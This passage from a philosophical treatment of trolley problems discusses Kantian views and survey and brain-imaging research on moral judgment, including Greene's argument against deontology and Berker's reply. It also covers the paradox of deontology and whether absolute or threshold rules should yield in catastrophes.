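A Kantian could favour the larger group without adding anything up. Schmidt reports a proposal by Timmermann for a rescuer who can reach either A on one island or B and C on another. The rescuer spins a wheel with an equal sector for each person. If it stops at B, he sails to B and, once there, has to save C as well. The same applies to B if it stops at C. A therefore has a 1/3 chance of rescue, while B and C each have a 2/3 chance.

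With a six-sector wheel of this kind, the bystander would turn the trolley five times out of six. But Schmidt would not let the bystander spin the wheel at all, because the workman, unlike Timmermann's islanders, who all need rescuing, is in no danger until somebody considers turning the trolley.

### Kleingeld's open question

Kleingeld leaves the question open, though she leans towards letting the bystander pull the lever because doing so uses nobody merely as a means. The plank case is a difficulty for her, because Kant condemns a drowning man who pushes another off a plank to save himself, even though he uses nobody either. She could reply that the drowning man puts his own life before another person's, while the bystander has nothing to gain.

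*Can Kant tell us what to do?* supports her in part, although it doesn't endorse her verdict. It argues that perfect duties do not automatically outrank imperfect ones, because both rest on the same requirement to act on maxims that every rational being could accept. Imperfect duties leave latitude because our limited powers sometimes keep us from achieving the ends they set, but we are never free to abandon those ends.

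If that is right, Schmidt and Mahon have to show that the ground for sparing the workman is stronger than the ground for saving the five. Calling one duty perfect and the other imperfect is not enough to settle the case. Someone who wants to pull the lever has to show the reverse. Kant did not explain how to compare the two grounds.

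## The brain-scanning studies: can judgments about these cases be trusted?

Foot, Thomson and Kamm all test their principles against people's judgments about particular cases. Greene argues that this is a mistake, because the judgments that favour deontology come from an emotional reaction to something morally unimportant. Whether he is right depends partly on what people judge and why.

### What people say

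PhilPapers, an online index of philosophy, invited 7,685 philosophers to take a survey in 2020, and 1,785 of them completed it. About 63 per cent accepted or leaned towards pulling the lever in Switch, while 13 per cent preferred to leave it alone. In Footbridge, 22 per cent favoured pushing the man and 56 per cent opposed it. The others were undecided, found the question unclear or gave some other answer.

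The survey question was what one *ought* to do, so there was no suitable option for a philosopher who thinks, as Thomson did in 1985, that the bystander may pull the lever but doesn't have to. Some respondents who wrote in their own answer used the word "permissible".

In *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020) collected answers from 70,000 visitors to a website about the ethics of driverless cars. In every country, visitors were most willing to sacrifice the one in Switch, less willing in Loop and least willing in Footbridge. In *Third- and concerned-party positions in moral dilemmas*, Nonami, Ohtomo and colleagues (2026) asked Japanese adults whether sacrificing the one would be right or wrong. The table shows how many people favoured the sacrifice in each survey.

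| Respondents | Switch | Loop | Footbridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,785 philosophers | 63% | not asked | 22% |
| 70,000 website visitors in 42 countries (average of countries) | 81% | 72% | 51% |
| 1,135 adults in Japan | 51% | not asked | 21% |

The website's figure for Footbridge is surprisingly high compared with Hauser's earlier online survey, in which only about 10 per cent of respondents approved of the push. Awad and colleagues estimate that a third of their participants were young, college-educated men, and they cite evidence that approval of such sacrifices has risen over the past few decades. The percentages depend a lot on who answers and how the question is worded, but the order of the cases is much more stable.

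In *Situational factors shape moral judgements in the trolley dilemma*, Bago, Kovacs and colleagues (2022) surveyed 27,502 people in 45 countries, who rated how acceptable an act was on a scale from 1 to 9. According to *Beyond Trolleyology*, a review of this research, people in all 45 countries were more favourable to the sacrifice in Switch than in Footbridge. Bago and colleagues excluded 81 per cent of participants from the main analysis, often because those people already knew dilemmas of this kind. Most results were similar when the researchers included everyone.

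Smaller studies from 2026 still find the usual pattern. *Free will and trolley dilemmas* (Andrade, Gamboa and Campo-Redondo, 2026) reports it among Venezuelan students, although those who had just read a passage denying free will were less willing to pull the lever.

Awad and colleagues infer from the common order that basic cognitive processes, and not cultural norms, explain it. *Cross-cultural differences in resolving sacrificial dilemmas* objects that they gave no evidence for this. Different cultures could share a norm against throwing people off bridges. And whatever explains the agreement, people everywhere could be making the same mistake.

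### Two people or one

Nobody in these surveys had to harm anyone, so the psychologist Dries Bostyn and his colleagues gave 794 people a real choice. Bostyn describes the experiment in *What a real-life 'trolley problem' reveals about morality*. Three volunteers sat with electrodes on their wrists, and two of them were about to receive a painful but safe electric shock. The participant could let this happen or walk up to the third volunteer, look him in the eye and press a button on his shoulder to give him the shock instead.

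Participants' answers to a set of imaginary dilemmas two weeks earlier only moderately predicted what they did in the laboratory. In an earlier experiment, *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, people had to decide whether to shock one mouse to spare five others. They didn't know the shocks were fake. Their answers to imaginary dilemmas did not predict their choices at all.

Bostyn and colleagues then made each participant choose again. *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys* reports that about a third changed their decision, mainly to share out the pain. Other participants said that the pair at least had each other for company, or that fate had decided who sat where and they did not want to be responsible for choosing a victim.

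This is a reason not to treat everyone who spares the one as a deontologist and everyone who spares the two as a consequentialist. It has less bearing on Footbridge, because the button redirects a shock from two people to one, as the lever redirects the trolley, and nobody uses the third volunteer's body to protect the other two. A painful shock is also very different from death. Even if we knew exactly what people would do, we could not infer from that what they ought to do.

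### Dilemmas in a scanner

Greene's argument began with a study of what happens in people's brains when they consider these cases. In *An fMRI Investigation of Emotional Engagement in Moral Judgment*, Greene and colleagues (2001) used functional magnetic resonance imaging, which measures changes in blood flow as a sign of brain activity. They ran two experiments with nine participants each. The participants read 60 dilemmas and judged whether the act described in each was appropriate.

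Twenty of the dilemmas had nothing to do with morality. The researchers classified 21 of the others as "personal", including Footbridge, and 19 as "impersonal", including Switch. A dilemma was personal if the act was likely to cause serious bodily harm to a particular person or group, and if the harm did not come from deflecting an existing threat onto someone else.

While participants considered personal dilemmas, the scans showed more activity in areas that earlier research had linked to emotion, and less in areas linked to working memory. Participants also seemed to take longer to judge a personal harm appropriate than to judge it inappropriate. Greene and colleagues suggested that people who approved of pushing the man had to overcome an emotional response first.

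Greene developed this into a dual-process theory of moral judgment. According to the theory, automatic emotional responses produce typically deontological judgments, such as "one must not push the man", while slower, controlled reasoning produces typically consequentialist ones.

The evidence from response times did not hold up when Jonathan McGuire and three colleagues reanalysed the data in 2009. They found that a few dilemmas had produced the whole difference in response times. In one of them, an architect considers pushing his unpleasant boss off a building. Nearly everyone rejects this at once, without having to resist an argument for saving more lives. When McGuire and colleagues removed the dilemmas in which almost nobody approved of the act, the difference disappeared.

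Greene (2009), in *Dual-process morality and the personal/impersonal distinction*, accepted that this overturned his reading of the response times, but argued that later work gave the theory better support. For example, patients with damage to frontal brain areas that contribute to emotion are unusually willing to approve of pushing the man. People also approve of it more often after watching a funny video clip, which presumably weakens the unpleasant feeling. Nonami and colleagues cite a study by Ezequiel Gleichgerrcht and Liane Young in which people who approved of the push showed less empathic concern than people who rejected it, with no such difference in Switch.

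There was also a problem with how the studies classified the dilemmas. Thomson thought redirecting a threat was morally different from creating a new one, and the definition of a "personal" dilemma included that difference. The scans therefore could not show whether people were responding to close-up violence or to a distinction that a deontologist might defend.

### Poles, trapdoors and speedboats

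Greene, Cushman and colleagues tried to separate these possibilities in later experiments, reported in *Pushing Moral Buttons* (2009). They recruited people in public places in New York and Boston and gave each person one of four versions of Footbridge. Depending on the version, the agent, Joe, could push a workman with his hands, push him with a pole, or drop him through a trapdoor using a switch that was either nearby or some distance away.

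Participants thought pushing the man with a pole was about as bad as pushing him by hand, so touching him made no significant difference. Neither did Joe's distance from him. But participants rated using the pole as less acceptable than using the nearby switch. Greene and colleagues concluded that people object to *personal force*, meaning that the force that hits the victim comes from the agent's own muscles.

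They found the same thing with speedboats. Joe's boat is too heavy to reach five drowning swimmers in time unless he gets rid of a passenger who can't swim. On a scale from 1 (forbidden) to 7 (obligatory), the average rating was 2.28 when he pushed the passenger with his hands and 2.33 when he used an oar, but 3.3 when he accelerated so that the passenger fell off the back.

In all these cases, Joe needs to put the man in front of the trolley or get the passenger off the boat. To test whether force matters when the harm is only a side effect, the researchers gave 366 other people one of four further cases:

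- **Loop**, in which the workman's body stops the trolley.
- **Loop with a weight**, in which a heavy object behind the workman stops the trolley, so that his death contributes nothing.
- **A collision**, in which Joe runs across a narrow footbridge to reach a switch and knocks a man off on the way.
- **An obstacle**, in which Joe must deliberately push the man off the footbridge to reach the switch.

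Only the deliberate push received significantly lower ratings than the others. Participants were much more tolerant of knocking a man off by running into him, although this involves just as much muscular force. Intention and personal force seemed to matter only when both were present.

Bago and colleagues repeated some of these comparisons around the world. They measured the effect of force by comparing dropping a man through a trapdoor to pushing him with a pole, and the effect of intention by comparing the same drop to turning the trolley in Switch. The table shows how many points the average rating fell on their nine-point scale.

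| Group of countries | From trapdoor to pole | From Switch to trapdoor |
|---|---|---|
| Eastern | 0.85 | 0.99 |
| Southern | 1.10 | 1.47 |
| Western | 0.59 | 1.46 |

People everywhere disliked the use of force, as Greene expected. But they also rated the trapdoor case considerably lower than the lever case, even though Joe only works a switch to open the trapdoor. In every group of countries, that gap was larger than the gap between the trapdoor and pole cases. Most of the difference between the lever and pole cases is therefore not due to physical force.

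It is less clear that intention explains the rest. The trapdoor case differs from Switch in what the agent intends, but Joe also moves a man into the trolley's path instead of moving the trolley towards a man. The two versions of Loop are a cleaner test because the agent turns the same trolley in both, and Greene and colleagues found no significant effect of intention there. When they reanalysed 19 other dilemmas, however, the average rating for those without personal force was 3.58 out of 7 when the harm was a means and 4.25 when it was a side effect. The psychology is probably too messy for any one of the philosophers' principles to describe.

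The deliberate push on the narrow footbridge is also a problem for defenders of the means principle. Joe doesn't need the man's body for anything and, like Foot's rescuer on the narrow road, would prefer to find the way empty. Greene and colleagues classified the push as harming someone as a means, but on Kleingeld's account Joe does not use the man at all. People still disapprove strongly of the push, so the means principle can't fully explain why they object to it.

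### Greene's argument against deontology

In *The Secret Joke of Kant's Soul* (2008), Greene used this kind of research to argue that deontological moral philosophy is mostly rationalisation. With his later findings about force added, the argument has four steps:

1. People refuse to push the man because the idea sets off an automatic emotional alarm.
2. The alarm responds to features, such as personal force, that do not matter morally.
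3. People readily invent reasons for judgments when they don't know what caused them.
4. Deontological principles agree with the alarm so closely that they are probably reasons of this invented kind.

Greene supports the third step with an experiment by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson. Shoppers chose the best of several items on display and explained their choice. The items were identical, and people tended to choose whichever was on the right, but they explained their choice by pointing to the item's qualities.

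For the fourth step, Greene imagines a woman who explains in detail after her dates why she liked one man and not another. A friend notices that she likes nearly all the very tall ones and almost none of the others. She may sincerely believe she likes them for their wit and charm, but height explains her preferences better. Similarly, Greene thinks it would be a strange coincidence if philosophers had discovered by pure reasoning rights and duties that happened to match our emotional reactions.

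He also explains the alarm by evolution. Our ancestors could hurt one another with their hands or a club, so a strong aversion to that kind of violence would have helped them live together. They had no switches that could kill a stranger at a distance. If the alarm evolved for such conditions, the fact that it goes off at the push but not at the lever is no evidence that pushing is wrong or that pulling the lever is right.

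In *Beyond point-and-shoot morality*, Greene (2014) compares the mind to a camera with automatic settings and a manual mode. The automatic settings are quick and usually good enough for familiar situations, but a photographer should switch to manual in unusual conditions. Greene thinks we should likewise reason our way through unfamiliar moral problems, and that doing so favours certain forms of consequentialism.

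### Does the neuroscience do any work?

In *The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience*, Berker (2009) replies that such arguments face a dilemma. Their case against deontological judgments may rest on the claim that these judgments are emotional or have an evolutionary origin, or on the claim that they respond to something morally irrelevant.

The first kind of argument is weak. An emotional response can be a good guide to right and wrong, as when someone is horrified at seeing a man torture a child. Assuming that judgments based on emotion are less reliable than judgments based on calculation would beg the question. An evolutionary origin does not distinguish the two sides either, since natural selection presumably also shaped the concern for other people's lives that makes us want to save the five.

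The second kind of argument is better, but it rests entirely on the claim that personal force is morally irrelevant. We decide that by thinking about morality, not by scanning brains, and anyone who accepts it can dismiss a judgment based on personal force without knowing which part of the brain produced it. Berker concludes that the neuroscience plays no real part in the argument.

Berker also doubts that "personal" harms are the ones deontologists object to. In his version of Kamm's turntable case, a bystander pushes the turntable to save the five, and it crushes someone standing nearby. Many deontologists would permit this, even though the bystander kills someone with a push.

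Berker's argument succeeds against the brain scans, but experiments on behaviour can still be useful. Before anyone compared the pole and trapdoor cases, a person might have believed that she objected to both only because they use the man. Learning that her objection is stronger when somebody pushes gives her a reason to be less confident in that extra strength. She still needs the moral premise, as Greene accepts, but she also needs the experiment to learn that the premise applies to her.

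This supports a much narrower conclusion than Greene wants. It discredits only the difference between people's judgments about the pole and the trapdoor, which deontologists never needed because they say that dropping the man through a trapdoor is wrong too. To discredit the difference between the trapdoor and the lever, Greene would have to show that its cause is also morally irrelevant, and deontologists have long argued that it matters whether one uses a person or redirects a threat.

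Greene took up this point in *Moral Tribes* (2013), suggesting that the alarm checks our plans for harmful steps but is too simple to track their side effects. If so, we object more to harming someone as a means only because the alarm misses the harms we cause as side effects. This is a reasonable guess about psychology, but the last step again depends on the moral claim that the distinction between means and side effects has no importance of its own, which defenders of the doctrine of double effect and the means principle deny.

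### Too little information

Allen Wood has another objection to relying on these judgments, unrelated to emotion. In *Humanity as an End in Itself* (2011), he argues that trolley cases leave out most of what we would need to know to make a moral decision. We learn little besides how many people will die on each track, so it is not surprising if the numbers seem to be all that matters.

Wood points out that in real life the law keeps bystanders away from railway switches, because someone who doesn't understand the signals could easily kill people. We would also want to know who let people onto the tracks and why the trolley had no working brakes. Wood thinks that philosophers who set all this aside encourage us to see such deaths as a choice between two numbers, when a decent society would try to prevent anyone from having to make that choice.

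The legal scholar Barbara Fried is more concerned about the certainty in trolley cases. In *What Does Matter?* (2012), she argues that they make an unusual kind of harm look typical. The bystander knows exactly who will die if she acts and who will die if she doesn't, but most of the harm people do to one another comes from acts that are only risky. Someone who drives to work or builds a bridge exposes many people to a small chance of death, and nobody can say beforehand who the victims will be.

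Fried thinks principles drawn from trolley cases give almost no help with such risks. A strict constraint against killing can't forbid every act that might kill somebody, because then nobody could drive. But if deontologists allow an act when its risk is small enough compared with its benefits, they seem to be doing the kind of weighing they reject in Footbridge. This is a serious difficulty for deontology, and it would remain even if our judgments about trolleys were perfectly reliable.

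Kamm's comparison with scientific experiments partly answers both of them. Just as a physicist removes friction to study gravity, a philosopher can remove uncertainty to see whether using a person matters by itself. But this works only if people set aside what they know about the world. Greene and colleagues asked participants how likely Joe's plan would be to succeed in real life. Those who expected a worse outcome than the one described gave the act lower ratings, even though the instructions had told everyone to suspend disbelief. The researchers could adjust for this, which a philosopher consulting her own intuition can't do. They still found an effect of personal force, so doubts about stopping a trolley with a man's body don't explain everything.

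Wood makes the more radical claim that moral principles should not rest on intuitions about cases. As he understands Kant, we begin with a fundamental principle, the worth of humanity as an end in itself, which we have to defend by philosophical argument. We then work out more specific duties by interpreting what that principle requires in the conditions of human life. Such a principle need not produce a verdict on every imaginary emergency, and a surprising verdict does not refute it.

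Greene's experiments are not a problem for a Kantian who takes this view. If the principle never depended on our horror at pushing the man off the bridge, explaining that horror cannot undermine it. But she can no longer defend the principle by saying that it explains why we spare him. She has to rely on Kant's arguments for the formula of humanity, which are not very strong.

### What is left for the deontologist

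How much a deontologist loses depends on which judgments she has to give up. She would lose little by giving up only those that come from personal force. Foot's judge frames an innocent man without touching him, and the doctors who make a poisonous gas never go near the patient it kills, yet most people who consider these cases still think the killings are wrong.

Giving up every judgment about imaginary rescues would damage some theories far more than others. Thomson's exemption for redirected threats and Kamm's Principle of Permissible Harm would lose most of their support, since both rest mainly on judgments about cases.

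Quinn's argument about whose body it is would hold up better if judgments about these cases proved unreliable, because it starts from a claim about what people are entitled to rather than a feeling about trolleys. A consequentialist may still reject that claim. Kant's argument from the worth of rational beings would also hold up, though it would keep its weaknesses. So would Thomson's lottery among the six workers, which supports pushing the man as well as pulling the lever.

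Consequentialists also need a starting point. Nobody has shown experimentally that five deaths are worse than one, which Taurek denied, or that we ought always to bring about the best result. Greene can say that careful reasoning leads people to these claims, but reasoning needs premises, and consequentialists must eventually accept some premise because it just seems right. That premise rests on a moral intuition, so they cannot dismiss all moral intuitions.

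The remaining arguments do not support all the usual verdicts. If the man on the bridge has a say over his own body that can override the needs of five others, so does the workman on the side track. A deontologist who stopped relying on judgments about cases would still have a reason not to push the man, but she might have to agree with Thomson's later view that the bystander should not pull the lever.

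## One push to prevent five murders: is it rational to keep the rule?

Suppose five killers are standing on five bridges, each about to push a man to his death. You are on a sixth bridge, next to a man whose fall would set off an alarm and scare all five killers away. Nothing else will stop them. If you push him, one man will die instead of five.

Most deontologists think you still must not push him. In Footbridge they could say that killing is worse than letting die, but here both options involve killing. Whatever makes pushing a man off a bridge so bad, five pushes seem to involve more of it than one.

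Robert Nozick raised this problem, known as the paradox of deontology, in 1974, when he asked whether it is irrational to keep to a constraint instead of minimising violations of it. Samuel Scheffler pressed it in the 1980s, and *The Paradox of Deontology* (Bruns 2021) quotes his remark that constraints have a "distinct air of paradox". The critic need not care only about happiness, since someone who cared only about minimising violations of people's rights would also tell you to push.

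Even if the killers are to blame, you still have to decide what to do. Bruns agrees that you would never face this choice if everyone kept the rule, but the killers are about to break it.

Bruns divides the paradox into two puzzles. The rationality paradox is how you can object to pushing yet refuse to reduce the number of pushes. If you answer that refusing serves some other aim, you face the value paradox, which is how you can care so much about that aim when five people are about to be murdered.

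### Clean hands

The usual answer is that constraints give us agent-relative reasons. Your aim is not to push anyone yourself, and you achieve it by leaving the man alone. This is consistent, just as it is consistent to keep a promise when breaking it would get two other people to keep theirs.

Still, keeping the rule does sound self-absorbed, since five men die so that you can avoid killing one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that many people find a "narcissistic flavor" in theories of this kind. These theories are not egoism, since your duties still concern other people, but their emphasis on you can be unattractive in the same way.

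A deontologist can reply that you may refuse for the sake of the man beside you, who has a claim against you that you not throw him off a bridge, rather than out of concern for your own moral purity. Steuwer (2023), in *Constraints, you, and your victims*, defends an answer based on the relation between an agent and her would-be victims. The five other men have the same kind of claim against the killers, but they can ask you only for help, and Foot thought the duty to help was less strict than the duty not to kill.

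This answer is much better than one about moral purity. The critic will say that if you took such claims seriously, you would want people to violate as few of them as possible. But a claim against you is first of all a demand about how you treat the person who has it, so you can respect the man's claim without trying to maximize how many claims are respected.

### Inviolable or saveable

Kamm's answer, which doesn't depend on who does the pushing, is that persons are highly inviolable, meaning that there are things nobody may do to them even for a greater good. If you were permitted to push one man to prevent five pushes, it would be permissible to push anyone whenever this would prevent more pushes. Everyone would then be less inviolable, including the five men you saved.

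If pushing is forbidden, the killers still violate five people, but they don't change what it is permissible to do to them. The five remain people whom nobody may push. Pushing the sixth man can't protect this status, because if it were permissible to push him, none of the six would have it. It is therefore not irrational to keep the rule when breaking it would prevent five murders.

One objection is that being so inviolable might be nice, but that is no evidence that we are. In *On Defending Deontology*, McNaughton and Rawling challenge Kamm, Quinn and Nagel's attempts to defend constraints by appealing to a value, and would rather say, like Ross, that what is right does not depend on what is good.

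The harder objection is that a rule against pushing makes people more inviolable but less "saveable", since morality then forbids some ways of saving them. It isn't obvious which is worth more. Men who did not yet know which bridge they would be standing on would each be safer if you were going to push, like the six workers in Thomson's lottery, so they might reasonably prefer to be saveable.

Bruns answers by giving people's moral standing priority over what might happen to them. Someone who already accepts that priority can use it to show that constraints are coherent. Bruns does not expect to persuade utilitarians, who will reject that priority.

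### Adding up wrongs, or ignoring them

One could instead deny that five murders are a greater wrong than one. Each victim suffers only his own murder, so there is no larger wrong to weigh against the one you would commit by pushing.

But nobody suffers all five deaths in Switch either. By the same reasoning, five deaths there are no worse than one, and the bystander has no reason to pull the lever. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that if the trolley were heading for the one, she would have no reason *not* to turn it towards the five. Taurek accepted that the numbers don't count, but few deontologists agree with him, and avoiding the paradox is not a good enough reason to adopt his view.

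The legal philosopher Joseph Raz argued that some reasons are *exclusionary*, meaning they are reasons not to act on certain other reasons. A soldier who receives an order, for example, may think he should not act on his own view of its merits. Similarly, the chance to prevent five murders might be a real reason to push, but one that the rule bars you from acting on. You could then keep the rule without denying that five murders are worse than one.

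The deontologist still has to explain why the rule should exclude that reason. People often do better by following a rule or an authority when they are tired, biased or badly informed. This would be an excellent argument for distrusting yourself on a real bridge, but here you know that the alarm will work. The argument also appeals to better results, so a consequentialist could use it too. If the deontologist says instead that the man's claim excludes the other reason, she is relying on the claim she has to defend.

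### When all six pushes are yours

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the later violations might be your own, a version of the paradox it credits to Christa Johnson (2019). Suppose you will push five men off bridges next week unless you push one today. If your aim is to push as few people as possible, you should push him. The simple agent-relative answer then recommends what it was supposed to forbid. Wanting to keep your own hands clean doesn't help either, since pushing him means you commit one murder instead of five.

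If you will still be in control of yourself next week, you should refuse to push anyone today and refuse again then. If a drug will make you push the five, it is less clear that you will be doing wrong. If you have already set up five machines that will do the pushing, you are in much the same position as Thomson's surgeon who poisoned his own patients, and she thought he still must not cut up a healthy man to save them.

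To get this verdict, an agent-relative constraint has to refer to the present as well as to you. Hammerton (2017), in *Agent-Relativity and the Foundations of Moral Theory*, calls such rules moment-relative. Your aim at each moment is then not to push anyone *now*. This works, but looks arbitrary unless something explains why the present matters so much. The man's claim against what you are about to do to him can explain it, because that claim doesn't get weaker if you will wrong other people later.

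Kamm's answer and the refusal to add up wrongs both still work if you would commit the later murders yourself, because neither depends on who commits them. Raz's idea still works if the reasons the rule excludes also include preventing your own future violations.

Hammerton thinks cases involving different agents and moments create a trilemma for deontologists. Their view may turn out to be a form of consequentialism in which each person has her own ranking of outcomes, it may fail to tell people what to do in cases where common sense does, or it may commit them to an implausible claim against aggregation.

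Foot's tram driver shows why this is a problem. He will kill somebody whatever he does, so a rule against killing now doesn't help him choose. A rule to kill as few people as he can now would help, but it looks like an instruction to get the best result. Portmore (2021) welcomes this in *Consequentializing Constraints* and argues that constraints fit better into an agent-relative consequentialism than into the standard deontological framework.

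A deontologist can answer that minimising violations makes sense for the driver because he will violate somebody's claim whichever way he steers. On the bridge, you can leave the man alone and violate nobody's claim.

### What an onlooker should hope

Suppose a woman is watching from the riverbank, too far away to do anything. Should she hope that you push the man? She wouldn't be killing anyone herself, and there would be four fewer murders if you pushed him.

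The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell, a consequentialist, thinks this embarrasses deontologists who rely on agent-relative reasons. Chappell's *Why Constraints are Agent Neutral* (2021) describes one of them, Ard, who watches the footbridge case and shouts at the agent to push. When the agent invites Ard to do it himself, Ard refuses because it would be wrong. He admits it would be wrong for the agent too, but says that is not his concern. Chappell has more respect for Anders, who tackles the agent to the ground to save the man on the bridge.

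Kieran Setiya argued in *Must Consequentialists Kill?* (2018) that when you should not harm one person to benefit others, "you should not want others to do so either". On this view the woman should hope you leave the man alone, even though she knows five others will be murdered. Tom Dougherty pointed out in 2013 that a constraint can give everyone the same aim, namely that nobody kills to prevent more killings by others.

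Chappell's newer paradox is directed at this view. Chappell's *The Cost of Constraints* (2021) compares four outcomes, which look like this on the bridges:

- **Five killings:** You leave the man alone, and the killers push their five victims.
- **Successful prevention:** You push the man, the alarm goes off, and the other five live.
- **Failed prevention:** You push the man to save the five, but the alarm doesn't work, and all six die.
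- **Six killings:** You push the man for fun, and the killers push their five victims.

If Setiya is right, the woman should prefer five killings to successful prevention. She should also think failed prevention is no worse than six killings, since the same people die and you at least meant well. She must therefore rank both successful and failed prevention between five killings and six.

Suppose we score five killings at −5 and six killings at −6. Successful prevention then scores less than −5, and failed prevention scores at least −6, so the gap between them is less than 1, the difference that one extra murder makes. But five people live if the alarm works and die if it doesn't. Once the woman has seen the man fall, it ought to matter enormously to her whether the alarm goes off. Chappell assumes only that saving all five should matter more than preventing one typical murder, not that murders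 add up as neatly as these numbers.

Setiya had considered a similar puzzle and accepted that two random murders are preferable to one killing that prevents five. In a passage Chappell quotes, Setiya explains that when people can be saved only by wrongly killing someone else, "the damage has been done." This is hard to believe when the five men are still alive. In *A New Paradox of Deontology* (2020), Chappell notes that even deontologists would prefer one death to five if lightning killed the one and this prevented the other killings. If lightning knocked the man off your bridge and set off the alarm, nobody would say it was too late to help the five.

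A defender of Setiya could say that the woman's preferences depend on what is still possible. Before you push, she wants you to leave the man alone. Afterwards that is no longer possible, and she can care as much as anyone about whether the alarm works. This avoids the contradiction, but it means she has no single ranking of all four outcomes.

According to Chappell's *Deontologists Shouldn't Vote*, most deontologists who have commented on the argument prefer a simpler way out, which Chappell calls "quiet" deontology: you must not push, but other people may hope that you do. One journal rejected the paper on the grounds that all contemporary deontologists obviously held this view. Quiet deontologists rank successful prevention above five killings, so the newer paradox does not affect them.

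Chappell's *Replacing Unfortunate Norms* gives a case that supports preferring one killing to five deaths. You see a headline announcing that the footbridge case has really happened. Before you read the article, do you hope to learn that one person was killed or that five died? Chappell thinks a decent person would hope that only one was killed. Many people who would never push the man themselves will probably agree.

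However, Chappell thinks quiet deontologists should keep out of the way. Suppose a robot will push the man if a majority of the onlookers vote for it. Chappell says the deontologists should abstain and let the only utilitarian present cast the deciding vote. On this view, they should also stop opposing policies that would have better results.

This doesn't follow from what they hope. A commenter on *Why Constraints are Agent Neutral* suggested there may be a constraint against letting someone die as a means. An onlooker close enough to stop the push would then have to stop it, even if she wished she were too far away. Chappell accepts that a deontologist could say this, but still finds the wish odd. Quiet deontologists can also oppose a policy of killing for the greater good because officials, unlike people in thought experiments, often misjudge the results.

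It is also not so strange to hope that someone will not do her duty. If a mother has a duty to save her own child, a stranger may still wish that she would save two other children instead. Chappell sets aside cases of partiality towards loved ones, and you have no such tie to the man on the bridge. But you would be the one killing him, which gives you a reason that the woman on the riverbank does not have.

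The quiet view is therefore the best form of deontology here, as long as it is based on the man's claim against being pushed now, and not on your wish to avoid doing wrong yourself. It forbids the push even if pushing him would stop you from committing the later murders yourself. Under this view, the bystander in Switch still has a reason to save five people rather than one.

Defenders of the rule have to concede that keeping it can lead to more violations of the claims it protects, and that a decent onlooker may be right to hope that you break it. They also have to defend the premise that the man's claim is strong enough to forbid the push when five lives are at stake. Even if it is, the claim might not be strong enough to forbid the push in a catastrophe.

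## The hidden bomb: absolute rules and catastrophic outcomes

Suppose the runaway trolley is full of explosives and heading for a town of a thousand people, or a city of a million. Pushing the man off the footbridge is still the only way to stop it. If the means principle allows no exceptions, it forbids the push no matter how many people would die.

The standard example is a hidden nuclear device that will kill huge numbers of people unless someone tortures or kills an innocent person. Johnson (2019), in *How Deontologists Can Be Moderate (and Why They Should Be)*, describes a series of bombs that will kill everyone from Washington to Boston. Janik can disarm them only with a detonator implanted in an innocent stranger, and removing it would kill the stranger.

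Many people think a theory is refuted if it forbids Janik to kill the stranger. Philosophers call this kind of objection a *reductio ad absurdum*, because it rejects a rule for leading to an absurd result. The rule doesn't contradict itself, so the objection succeeds only if we are more confident that killing the stranger is permissible than that the rule is correct.

### Though the world perish

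Absolutists hold that some acts are wrong however bad the consequences of not doing them. In 1795, Kant endorsed the Latin saying "Let justice be done, though the world perish." An absolutist can agree that millions of deaths would be a tragedy and that Janik would find it agonising to stand by, but still think he must not kill the stranger.

Her best argument is about the stranger himself. If Janik may not kill him to save five people but may kill him to save a million, his claim not to be killed seems to have depended all along on how many other people his death would save. He has as much to lose in either case, and none of the million has more to lose than each of the five had.

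This is a serious argument, but the stranger's claim could stay the same while the reason to override it grew with the number of people at risk. An absolutist who denies that the reason grows has to agree with Taurek that the numbers don't count. If she admits that it grows, she has to explain why it can never become strong enough to override the claim.

She could also point out that nobody in real life is as well informed as Janik. An official who wants to torture a prisoner to find a bomb may be wrong about the bomb, about the prisoner, or about whether torture will work. That is an excellent reason for a law that bans torture without exception, but it depends on the bad results of allowing exceptions, and we can't use it to decide what Janik should do when he knows the facts.

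According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Anscombe went further and held that a truly moral person would not even consider breaking such a rule to avert a disaster. The encyclopedia dismisses this as rhetorical excess. Her view has some truth as a remark about character, since we would distrust a judge who kept working out how many lives would justify framing somebody. But if Janik refuses to think about his choice, the bombs will go off.

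Absolutism is not only a philosopher's position, and Germany's Federal Constitutional Court took a similar line in a judgment about hijacked airliners.

### Setting catastrophes apart

Some philosophers have tried to keep the rule by treating these cases as exceptional. Nozick usually wrote as if nothing could justify violating a person's rights against coercion, but he called these cases "moral catastrophes" and, as Huemer (2010) notes in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, nearly retracted his absolutism in a footnote. However, naming these cases doesn't settle what to do in them.

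Bernard Williams thought that situations of such horror are beyond morality and even reason, so in the end we just act. He expected that we would do what we had to, such as torturing an innocent person to prevent a nuclear holocaust. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that morality and reason would then give us no guidance just when choices became difficult. Williams seems to have an answer after all, because if torture is what we *have* to do, there must be some reason why it is better than letting the bomb go off.

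One could say instead that Janik would act wrongly but deserve praise for it. This doesn't help him decide, because he still has to choose between avoiding wrongdoing and earning praise. Or one could say that morality forbids the killing, while his reasons as a whole support it. He should presumably act on his reasons as a whole, but then it is hard to see why he should care what morality forbids.

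### Rules with a breaking point

Most deontologists who want to let Janik act adopt threshold deontology. They hold that you may not kill or torture an innocent person to save two or three others, but that you may, and perhaps must, if enough lives are at stake. In *Deontology at the Threshold* (2000), the legal philosopher Larry Alexander traces the name to a 1989 article on torture by Michael Moore, who called himself a "threshold deontologist".

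The threshold can be fixed or sliding. A fixed threshold is the same for every constraint, however minor, which is hard to believe. If it took 1,000 lives to justify breaking any rule, the householder could not lie to the murderer to save his friend. A sliding threshold is higher for more serious wrongs, so it takes much less to justify stepping on a snail than stepping on a baby.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that permissions may have thresholds too. Thomson thought that nobody is obliged to give up their life to save five strangers, but one could agree with her and still think that a person is obliged to do so to save a million.

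A threshold deontologist also has to say how to reason beyond the threshold. Suppose Janik may kill the stranger to save 1,000 people, and killing a second stranger would save two more. If only results matter beyond the threshold, he should kill the second stranger too. If each killing needs its own justification, the second killing would have to save another 1,000 people. The second answer fits much better with the idea that each stranger has a claim of his own.

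### One more person in the village

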